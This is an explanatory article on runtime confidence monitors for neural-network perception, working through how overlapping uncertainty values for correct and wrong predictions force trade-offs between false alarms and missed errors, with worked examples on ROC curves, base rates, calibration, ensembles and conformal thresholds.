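# Runtime monitors built on neural-network confidence, and the errors caused by overlapping uncertainty values

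## How a confidence monitor works and how overlap makes it err

A neural network that classifies images gives an answer for every image it receives, including images that are blurred, ambiguous or unlike its training data. Some of those answers are wrong, and a wrong answer in a car, an aircraft or a hospital can injure people. A runtime monitor is a function that runs beside the network during operation and accepts or rejects each prediction. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys such monitors for perception systems, which interpret data from cameras and other sensors. The surveyed monitors read the network's inputs, internal layers or outputs without changing the network, so an engineer can add one without retraining the network.

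In many control systems, a monitor can check directly whether each answer is right, because the system can measure its own state and compare the measurement with a rule. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that perception allows no such comparison. The network is there to find out whether a pedestrian is standing in the road, and nobody supplies the true answer while the car is moving. A monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs of error, such as disagreement with another sensor, a violation of physics, a sudden change from one frame to the next, or something unusual in the network's computation.

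A confidence monitor uses a number computed from the network's output that tends to be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. The values for correct and wrong predictions overlap, so wherever an engineer sets the cut-off, the monitor accepts some wrong predictions and rejects some correct ones.

### From a camera image to a decision

Take a car with a forward camera and a network that sorts whatever stands ahead into three classes: vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. The last layer of the network computes one raw score z for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

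p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose one image produces the scores 4, 3 and 1. The softmax outputs are then about 0.705 for vehicle, 0.260 for pedestrian and 0.035 for cyclist, and the network predicts "vehicle", the class with the largest output. These outputs have the form of probabilities, and people usually read them that way, but the formula does not guarantee that predictions with an output of 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

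An uncertainty measure is a formula that gives each prediction a number u(x), where x is the input and a higher number means a less trustworthy prediction. The simplest one is 1 minus the largest softmax output, which gives our image an uncertainty value of 0.295. A confidence measure is an uncertainty measure with the sign reversed, and there are many more elaborate measures of both kinds. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) requires an uncertainty measure to rise strictly with the likelihood of an error, but real measures only approximate this.

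The monitor raises an alarm if u(x) exceeds the threshold t and otherwise accepts the prediction. Engineers choose t using selection data, which are labelled examples kept separate from the training and test data. With t = 0.25, our image triggers an alarm, and the prediction "vehicle" does not reach the brakes.

When the monitor rejects a prediction, the system has to do something else instead. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, treat detection as only one part of a safety monitor, which also needs a recovery action. They discuss an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for another moving vehicle. If the object in our image is a pedestrian and the monitor accepts the prediction "vehicle", the car only slows down in front of a person. A car that stopped for every object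 it sensed would avoid this mistake, but Ferreira and colleagues consider that policy too conservative because the car would so often be out of service. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe fallbacks for different settings. A car can switch on its warning lights and come slowly to a stop, a diagnostic system can pass the image to a doctor, and a customer service system can ask the user for more information. When the rejected prediction was correct, these fallbacks use time or money unnecessarily, and a needless emergency stop creates dangers of its own.

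*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made the largest softmax output the standard starting point for such monitors. It compared the outputs for correctly and wrongly classified test images from several datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network misclassified about 5% of the images, and its average output for those mistakes was still 80%. For misclassified handwritten digits, the average was 86%. An output of 80% is therefore weak evidence by itself that a prediction is correct. The outputs were still useful for ranking predictions, since correct ones tended to have higher outputs.

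Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, plotted the confidence values of correct and wrong predictions for a small network on CIFAR-10 and found that they "overlap considerably". The researchers attribute the overlap to the measure, which takes the largest output, whichever class it belongs to, and so by design gives wrong predictions high confidence values. The problem can be worse with unfamiliar inputs. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then fed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. Around 4,000 of the pictures received an output between 0.95 and 1, too high for any sensible threshold to reject.

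### Four outcomes, and several names for each

A prediction is correct or wrong, and the monitor accepts or rejects it, which makes four outcomes. Here, "positive" means "should be rejected". A wrong prediction is a true positive if the monitor rejects it and a false negative, or missed detection, if the monitor accepts it. A correct prediction is a false positive, or false alarm, if the monitor rejects it and a true negative if the monitor accepts it. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that the monitor rejects, the miss rate is the share of wrong predictions that it accepts, and coverage is the share of all predictions that it accepts. Weiss and Tonella use the same labels and describe the basic trade-off: a high threshold lets errors through, and a low one causes too many false alarms.

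Much of the literature uses other labels, so comparing published figures requires checking the labels first. Often the only difference is the sign. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) codes a correct prediction as 1 and accepts a prediction when its confidence is at least the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which covers monitors for text generated by language models, codes a safe text as 1 and raises an alarm when a score falls below the threshold. It also equates false alarms with type I errors and missed detections with type II errors in classical hypothesis testing.

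Papers also differ in which class they count as positive, which can reverse the meaning of a result. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts familiar inputs as positive. Its "FPR at 95% TPR" (false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Under the convention used here, that is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts rejection as positive, so it calls the corresponding quantity "FNR@95TNR", the false negative rate at a 95% true negative rate. A reader who assumed that the 2017 paper also counted rejection as positive would mistake missed errors for false alarms.

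Object detectors add another source of confusion because they have their own false positives and false negatives. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds. Its false positive is a box that matches no real object, and its false negative is an object without a box. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates the detector's errors from the monitor's in a study of runway detection from camera images during landing. It counts the detector as wrong on an image if the detector makes either kind of mistake, then checks whether the monitor rejected the image. A box drawn where there is no runway is a false positive for the detector, but if the monitor rejects that image, the rejection is a true positive for the monitor. The detector also has its own confidence threshold of 0.695, which determines which boxes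 it outputs and is separate from the monitor.

Whether a detection counts as wrong depends partly on the definition used. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) study car detection with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They count a box on a real car as wrong if it overlaps too little with the car's true outline or if it is a second box on the same car. Objects that the detector misses altogether are harder to handle, because there may be no box and so no uncertainty value to compare with a threshold. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) therefore monitor whole frames and try to predict whether the detector has missed anything in them.

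### A worked example

Suppose the network in the car classifies 10,000 images in clear weather and gets 200 of them wrong. Suppose also that the uncertainty values of the 9,800 correct predictions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and those of the 200 wrong predictions follow N(2,1). This scale is invented, whereas the measure 1 minus the largest output would run from 0 to 1. The difference doesn't affect the argument because a monitor uses only the order of the values. Stretching the scale and moving the threshold with it would leave the accepted predictions unchanged.

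About 95% of the correct predictions have values between −1.96 and 1.96, and about 95% of the wrong ones have values between 0.04 and 3.96. We call these ranges uncertainty intervals, which are different from the confidence intervals used in statistics. The two ranges overlap from 0.04 to 1.96, and about 46% of the correct predictions and 46% of the wrong ones fall inside the overlap.

An engineer who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of correct predictions will set the threshold at 1.645. The monitor then catches 128 of the 200 errors, misses 72, and raises 490 false alarms, so about one alarm in five flags a real error. Other thresholds give the following results.

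| Threshold | False alarms (of 9,800) | Missed errors (of 200) | Alarms that are right | Coverage | Errors among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 168 | 71% | 99.6% | 1.7% |
| 1.645 | 490 | 72 | 21% | 94% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1,555 | 32 | 10% | 83% | 0.4% |
| −0.33 | 6,150 | 2 | 3% | 36% | 0.05% |

With a threshold of 1.645, the monitor reduces the share of wrong predictions among those that reach the brakes from 2% to 0.8%. Each further reduction requires more false alarms per error caught. Cutting missed errors from 72 to 32 adds about 1,065 false alarms, or 27 for each additional error caught. Cutting them from 32 to 2, or 1% of all errors, adds about 4,600 more, or roughly 150 for each error. At that point, the monitor rejects nearly two thirds of the network's predictions.

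A more careful choice of threshold could not avoid this, because correct and wrong predictions can have the same uncertainty value. At any value u, the density of the wrong predictions is exp(2u − 2) times that of the correct ones, or about 7.4 times at u = 2, the approximate average for wrong predictions. But there are 49 times as many correct predictions overall, so around u = 2 they outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 7.4, or 6.6 to 1. A prediction with that value is therefore right 87% of the time. Errors form the majority only above a value of about 2.95. Because the monitor uses only the uncertainty value, it must treat correct and wrong predictions with the same value alike. To separate them, it would need a different number or an additional one.

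In real systems, some of the overlap may come from the monitor itself. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) measures the overlap between ranges of correct and incorrect behaviour and attributes it to two causes, ranges that are too coarse and a network that separates its classes poorly.

### ROC curves and AUROC

Each threshold gives a false-alarm rate and a share of errors caught. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for all thresholds. In the example, it passes through (5%, 64%), (16%, 84%) and (63%, 99%), with the false-alarm rate first. A monitor that raised alarms at random would follow the diagonal, catching 5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Choosing a threshold selects one point on the curve, called the operating point. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve but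 does not change the curve itself.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, the difference between a wrong prediction's value and a correct one's has mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The probability that this difference is positive is Φ(2/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the AUROC is about 0.92. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC stays the same if one counts correct predictions as positive and reverses the sign of the score.

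The monitor in the table above has an AUROC of 0.92, which is good by the standards of the field. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.93 on CIFAR-10, and they suggest a scale, which they call debatable and imprecise, on which anything above 0.90 is "excellent".

A monitor's AUROC can differ from how well it works in use because AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Yatbaz and colleagues tested monitors on recognising the LiDAR frames in which a detector had missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score had an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than chance, probably because frames with missed objects tend to be crowded, and among many objects there is usually one that the detector scores highly. Their best monitor, which uses statistics of the network's internal activations over four frames, reached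 0.704. It raised false alarms on 24% of the good frames when set to catch half of the bad ones, and on 64% when set to catch 90%. When set to catch 95%, it raised false alarms on 76% of the good frames, or nearly 3,900 of the 5,101 in the test set.

Small differences in AUROC can also accompany larger ones at the operating point. Yatbaz and colleagues lengthened the window from four frames to eight in a variant of the same monitor that used more of the network's layers. AUROC rose by only 0.005, but the false-alarm rate fell from 83% to 77% with the monitor set to catch 95% of bad frames. The drop in false alarms would matter far more to a designer who has to meet a demanding safety requirement.

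### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

AUROC also leaves out how common errors are. Neither the false-alarm rate nor the share of errors caught depends on this, because each is a proportion within one group. The share of alarms that are right, known as precision, does depend on it. If π is the share of predictions that are wrong, then

precision = (share caught × π) / (share caught × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π))

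At the threshold of 1.645, the monitor in the example catches 64% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. With π at 2%, the formula gives the 21% in the table. If both distributions and the threshold stayed the same but 2,000 of the 10,000 predictions were wrong, 76% of alarms would be right. If only 20 were wrong, 2.5% of alarms would be right. AUROC is 0.92 in all three cases. A better network can therefore make its monitor's alarms less likely to be right, even though the monitor itself is no worse.

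Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, do the same arithmetic for a different kind of monitor, one that flags failed runs of language models using software tools. In their test data, 87% of the runs had failed, and about 98% of the alarms were right. Alarms would be right less often if failures were much rarer, as they should be in practice. If the monitor still caught 63% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%, only 25% of alarms would be right if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% raises these figures to 38% and 10%, but the monitor then catches 58% of failures instead of 63%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first, and setting the threshold according to how many alarms the reviewers can handle.

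Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of errors caught, because it takes the base rate into account. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. For the CIFAR-10 network with an AUROC of 93%, Hendrycks and Gimpel report only 43% when errors are the positive class, against 5% for random guessing. When correct predictions are the positive class, the figure rounds to 100%.

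*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examines detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. At the threshold that catches 90% of the anomalous frames, the median was about 31,900 false alarms an hour, in footage with 36,000 frames an hour (ten a second). That median includes tests on footage from a different dataset than the detectors were trained on, where they did no better than chance. When the test footage came from the same dataset as the training data, the median was still about 26,400.

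### Overlap within a situation and between situations

The example so far covers only one situation, clear weather, in which the uncertainty values of correct and wrong predictions overlap. A situation is a set of operating conditions, such as clear weather, rain or far distance, with its own distribution of uncertainty values. Values can also overlap between situations, which is a separate problem. For example, a value typical of errors in clear weather may be common among correct predictions in rain.

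Suppose that raindrops on the lens raise the uncertainty values of correct predictions, which now follow N(0.8,1), while wrong predictions still follow N(2,1) and still make up 200 of 10,000. At the old threshold of 1.645, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 20%, or from 490 false alarms to about 1,950. The engineer can bring the rate back to 5% by raising the threshold to 2.445, but the monitor then misses 134 of the 200 errors, about two thirds. AUROC has dropped from 0.92 to 0.80 because the uncertainty values of correct and wrong predictions now overlap more, and changing the threshold can't reduce that overlap.

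A different kind of rain raises the uncertainty values of correct and wrong predictions alike by 0.8. The old threshold again produces a false-alarm rate of 20%, but this time the higher threshold of 2.445 restores the clear-weather performance exactly, with 5% false alarms and 72 missed errors. AUROC stays at 0.92 because the uncertainty measure still separates the two groups as well as in clear weather. Only the threshold needs to change, so a separate threshold for each situation solves the problem, provided that the system can identify which situation it is in.

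A change in conditions can increase both false alarms and accepted errors. Weiss and Tonella set a threshold on clean images of handwritten digits so that it would reject about 10% of correct predictions, and then applied it to corrupted versions of such images. For the simplest measure, the largest softmax output, the share of predictions accepted fell from 88% to 48%. Part of this drop was appropriate, since the network's accuracy had fallen from 96% to 74% and there were more errors to reject. But a rough calculation from their accuracy figures shows that the share of correct predictions rejected also rose, from about 9% to about 38%. Among accepted predictions, the share that were wrong rose from about 1% to about 4%.

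A shift in the other direction is easier to overlook. If a new situation lowered all the values in the example by 0.8, a monitor using the old threshold would raise false alarms on less than 1% of correct predictions but miss two thirds of the errors. Operators would see very few alarms and might well think the monitor had improved.

Patel and Jung observed such a shift when they took a threshold chosen for a LiDAR detector trained on nuScenes and applied it to one trained on KITTI. The median uncertainty of correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI. The threshold accepted about 8% of wrong detections on nuScenes but about 25% on KITTI. AUROC rose from 0.749 on nuScenes to 0.905 on KITTI, so an engineer who looked only at AUROC would have expected the monitor to do better there.

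## The case for a better uncertainty measure

One response to overlap is to replace the uncertainty measure. For each image, a network computes thousands of numbers, and the largest softmax output is only one of them. A formula that uses more of these numbers may give different values to correct and wrong predictions that now have the same value. On this view, the measure itself causes much of the overlap, and an engineer who keeps a poor measure will not find a good threshold for it.

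In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare a monitor's ranking with a perfect one, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. In the clear-weather example, the threshold of 1.645 accepts 94% of predictions, and 0.8% of those are wrong. Since 98% of the network's predictions are correct, a perfect ranking could accept 94% of them without error. Rabanser and Papernot attribute such gaps to several causes, including ambiguous inputs, networks too weak for the task, small samples and changed conditions. A better measure can address ranking error, the accuracy lost only because the measure puts predictions in the wrong order. They conclude that a monitor needs scores that reorder predictions, since rescaling the old scores does little.

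They also describe how to check whether the measure is at fault by training a second model to estimate, for each input, the probability that the first network is right. If the second model identifies errors better than the network's own confidence does, the confidence measure was missing available information. Corbière and colleagues, who blamed the largest output for the overlap they saw on CIFAR-10, built a confidence measure on this idea.

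### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A network can be uncertain for two reasons, and most measures respond mainly to one of them. Weiss and Tonella illustrate both with handwritten digits. One image could equally well be a 1 or a 4, and no amount of training would reveal which digit the writer meant. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. Only a more informative input, such as a sharper image, can reduce it. Another image shows the Roman numeral IV, which clearly means 4, but a network that has seen only Arabic numerals has no basis for reading it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing training data or a poorly chosen model, and more data can reduce it.

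According to *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022), most measures computed directly from a network's outputs target aleatoric uncertainty, while methods that compare several versions of a network typically approximate epistemic uncertainty. Either kind can cause an error, so the benchmarks in *probly* (2026) use total uncertainty to decide which predictions to reject and epistemic uncertainty alone to detect unfamiliar inputs.

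### Maximum probability and entropy

The camera image in the earlier example had softmax outputs of 0.705 for vehicle, 0.260 for pedestrian and 0.035 for cyclist. The simplest measure, 1 minus the largest output, gives 0.295 and ignores how the other two classes share the remainder. Entropy uses all the outputs:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

With natural logarithms, the three classes contribute 0.246, 0.350 and 0.118, so the entropy is 0.714. Entropy is 0 when one class has an output of 1, and it reaches its maximum, log 3 or about 1.10, when all three outputs are equal. If all of the remaining 0.295 went to pedestrian, the entropy would be about 0.61. If it were split equally between pedestrian and cyclist, the entropy would be about 0.81. The simplest measure gives 0.295 however the remainder is split. With only two classes, the larger output determines the smaller one, so both measures rank predictions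 identically.

Entropy comes from information theory and is still used alongside the largest output. For example, *ShiftGuard* (2026), which studies monitors for image classifiers, computes both with these formulas.

Both measures suit ambiguous inputs, because a digit halfway between a 1 and a 4 should produce two similar scores. They are less dependable for unfamiliar inputs. The softmax function divides a total of 1 among the classes the network was trained on, even if none of them fits. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the function uses exponentials, so a small increase in one score can change the outputs greatly. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, the largest output averaged 91%.

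### Calibration and temperature scaling

A network is calibrated if its outputs match how often it is right, so that 80 of every 100 predictions with an output of 0.8 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into bins B_m by confidence and compared the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence:

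ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because, once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the outputs more extreme.

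Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before applying the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Engineers choose T on held-out labelled data by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. With T = 2, the outputs for the camera image become 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. The network still predicts "vehicle", but with less confidence.

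Calibration makes an output easier to interpret, but a monitor depends only on the order of the values. With two classes, dividing the scores by one fixed temperature T cannot change that order. The largest output is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the larger score minus the smaller one, and it rises with d at every positive T. The ROC curve therefore stays the same. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which studies when reasoning models should decline to answer, states the same rule for questions with two options. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, concludes that calibration and the ranking of errors need separate tests.

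With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two predictions is more confident. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. Image A has outputs of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, while image B has one output of 0.40 and three of 0.20. A has the more confident prediction at T = 1. At T = 0.3, its largest output rises to 0.594, but B's rises to 0.771. A lower temperature widens the gap between the largest output and the others, and A gains less because its second-largest output is close to its largest. Rabanser and Papernot accept that this reordering can improve a monitor slightly but consider the effect inherently limited.

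Using more than one temperature removes the two-class restriction. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes a 2023 method that trains a small network to predict whether each pixel's label is correct. The method then fits one temperature for the pixels predicted to be correct and another for those predicted to be wrong. Two pixels can swap places in the confidence ranking if the small network predicts that the one with higher confidence is wrong.

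### Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

A single network's outputs do not show whether another network, trained equally well on the same data, would give a different answer. Engineers can check this directly with an ensemble. They train M networks from different random starting points, run all of them on each input and average their softmax outputs. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, date deep ensembles to a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Ensembles commonly use five networks, which requires five times the computation of a single network in both training and operation.

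Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same input many times. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which a dropout layer before the final layer switches off half the features and each image is run 20 times.

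In both methods, the members should agree on inputs that resemble the training data, because the data forced them all towards the same answer. On an unfamiliar input, nothing in training did so, and the members may diverge. The standard formula splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

H(average output) = average of the members' entropies + mutual information

The average entropy measures how unsure the members are individually, which people usually interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the total entropy leaves the mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree and is zero if they all give the same outputs. People usually interpret this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

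Suppose that two networks classify the camera image. The table shows three possible results, with outputs in the order vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist.

| First network | Second network | 1 − largest average output | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.705, 0.260, 0.035 | 0.705, 0.260, 0.035 | 0.295 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0 |
| 0.705, 0.260, 0.035 | 0.260, 0.705, 0.035 | 0.518 | 0.821 | 0.714 | 0.107 |
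| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.742 | 0.112 | 0.630 |

In the second row, each network has the same uncertainty as in the first, but the networks predict different classes, and this disagreement raises the total entropy from 0.714 to 0.821. In the third row, each network has almost no uncertainty, but they again predict different classes. A monitor that used only one of them would accept its answer with an uncertainty value of 0.02. The total entropy in the third row is close to that in the first, but almost all of it comes from disagreement.

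The second row also shows a weakness of mutual information, which is only 0.107 even though the two networks choose different classes, because both spread their outputs widely. Gillis and Trappenberg trace this criticism to a 2023 paper by Wimmer and colleagues, and describe alternatives that compare the members in pairs. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) instead uses the variance of each class's probability across members.

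Dropout's predictions can also agree because they come from variations on a single solution, whereas networks trained from different starting points tend to reach quite different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore expect dropout to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. Dropout and ensembles are both still standard options for runtime monitors, and Dario and colleagues list them among the approaches for vision-based landing.

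The formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty less cleanly than it appears to. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of brain scans, notes that a noisy scan may also differ from the training scans, so noise can make the ensemble members disagree. The split also depends on what the engineer plans to deploy. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), disagreement counts as uncertainty about the choice of model if the engineer will deploy only one member, but as part of the predictor's own entropy if the whole ensemble is deployed as a single predictor.

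### Energy

Softmax outputs depend only on the differences between scores. The scores 4, 3 and 1 produce the same outputs as 1, 0 and −2, although the second set is lower throughout and may mean that the network found little evidence for any class. Energy keeps this information. Liu and colleagues proposed it for detecting unfamiliar inputs in 2020, and *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) gives the formula as

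E(x) = −T log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T = 1, the first set of scores has an energy of −4.35 and the second has an energy of −1.35. Higher energy means a less trustworthy prediction, so a monitor could accept the first prediction and reject the second. This takes little extra computation, since the network has already computed the scores.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) uses energy to adjust how many classes a system lists as possible answers. It treats energy mainly as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but argues that ambiguous inputs also tend to have high energy. The energy formula does not guarantee this. If the pedestrian score in our image rose from 3 to 4, it would tie with the vehicle score, yet the energy would fall from −4.35 to −4.72, making the prediction look more trustworthy.

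### Distance from the training data

The layer before the output turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and images of the same class usually form a cluster. An input that belongs to none of the classes may land far from every cluster, even if the softmax output is high. The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to this problem in 2018, measures how far:

D(x) = min_c √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

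Here f(x) is the feature list, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Dividing by this variation means that, if the features are uncorrelated, a difference of 3 counts as 6 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 but as 1 in a feature with a standard deviation of 3.

*ShiftGuard* uses a simpler distance that treats each feature separately and measures only how far the input lies from the centre of the predicted class. It estimates the centres from correctly classified images in a reference set of 1,000.

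Distance from the training data is meant to catch inputs unlike that data, such as the Roman numeral. It may miss an ambiguous image, which can lie close to the training data in a region where two classes mix. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) therefore uses Mahalanobis distance to detect a lack of training data and the predicted class's probability to detect ambiguity.

### Recorded activation ranges

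Some monitors store the network's neuron activations on the training data and compare each new input's activations with them. In Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka's *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), the stored patterns show which neurons are on, meaning that their value is above zero. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images. During operation, it raises an alarm if the new pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than γ neurons. The number of differing neurons serves as an uncertainty value, and γ is the threshold.

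One test used a network that recognises traffic signs, with a monitor for stop signs. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 33% of validation images, and the network had misclassified only 10% of those. With γ = 3, it flagged 4.6%, of which 55% were errors. The monitor treats harmless variation as unfamiliar when γ is small, but would accept almost anything if γ were very large.

On/off patterns don't record how strongly each neuron responded. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) describes two monitors that keep this information. The Gaussian monitor computes, for each neuron and class, an interval that contains about 95% of the recorded values. It then counts how many neurons have new values inside their intervals and raises an alarm if too few do. Because it checks neurons one at a time, it can accept a combination of values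 that never occurred in training. The box monitor takes combinations into account by grouping the recorded values into clusters and drawing a multidimensional box around each cluster, but a single outlier can stretch a box. Hashemi and colleagues combine the two by forming the clusters first and then computing the 95% intervals within each one.

A measure of familiarity can also fail badly, even when it has a sound mathematical basis. Generative models learn the distribution of their training images and can compute a likelihood for any new image. But as Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) recall in *The Signal in the Noise*, models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs consistently assign higher likelihoods to images of digits than to photographs like those they were trained on. They keep the generative model and replace the measure. Their model turns random noise into images, and they run it backwards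 to turn an image into noise. A familiar image should yield values that look like independent draws from N(0,1), so they test whether the values follow that distribution and whether they are correlated. An unfamiliar image can fail these tests despite its high likelihood. This suggests that the formula may be at fault when the model itself contains the needed information.

### Measures for language models

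A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The simplest uncertainty measures take the negative logarithm of each chosen token's probability, then use the average or the maximum of these values. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies both to a robot whose model outputs movements as tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.47 and the maximum is 1.20. The third token's low probability determines the maximum but is diluted in the average. The paper also computes the entropy over all possible tokens at each position, which takes into account the alternatives the model did not choose.

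Token probabilities combine uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing entropy over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if a second model classifies each as implying the other. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times, with ten different wordings. Six answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of 2.30, while the three groups give 0.90. The semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant Canberra, but also if all ten meant Sydney, so this measure cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently.

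A third approach is to ask the model how confident it is. *Safety-Flag* tests this stated confidence alongside token probability and agreement between sampled answers, and finds it useful when token probabilities are unavailable. Gillis and Trappenberg consider stated confidence easy to obtain but fragile, because its calibration worsens on unfamiliar material and under prompts designed to mislead. They describe most current uncertainty measures for language models as heuristics, which researchers justify by showing a correlation with errors. A monitor built on such a measure may therefore need rechecking whenever the model, the prompt or the subject changes.

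## The case for fixing one error rate in advance

A better uncertainty measure reduces overlap but rarely removes it. An image that could equally well be a 1 or a 4 stays ambiguous whichever measure is used. A second view is that engineers should accept some overlap and decide before deployment which error to limit. They would then choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee that this error stays within the limit, and measure and report the other error.

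The clear-weather example shows why the engineer has to choose which error rate to fix. Suppose a safety requirement allows false alarms on at most 5% of correct predictions and also allows the monitor to miss at most 5% of wrong ones. The first limit requires a threshold of at least 1.645, because 95% of N(0,1) lies below that value. The second requires a threshold of at most 0.355, which is 1.645 below the wrong predictions' mean of 2, so no threshold satisfies both. At 1.645 the monitor misses 36% of wrong predictions, and at 0.355 it rejects 36% of correct ones. Both limits can be met only if the means are at least 3.29 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99.

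Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that even unlimited labelled data leave a trade-off between the two error rates, and that the overlap determines how severe it is. The main attraction of fixing one error rate in advance is that the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the measure. For example, when Luo and colleagues worsened the safety score in their method for warning systems, false alarms became more frequent, but the miss rate stayed within its limit. A poor measure therefore causes extra false alarms, which engineers can see in testing.

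A limit on an error rate is also easier to interpret than a confidence threshold. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies when to stop a language model's reasoning and accept its answer. The threshold needed for a given error rate varied widely between confidence signals, so the user sets the acceptable risk and the method computes the threshold from it. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) applied a confidence threshold of 0.5 to two detectors. One missed 17.3% of the images containing fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4%.

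Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) prefer to state the error rate that the application can tolerate, rather than assign a cost to each kind of error and minimise the total. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, they argue that meaningful costs are often hard to find, and give the example of the cost of an autopilot disengaging.

Several rules for choosing a threshold are in common use. On the 10,000 predictions in clear weather, they produce very different monitors.

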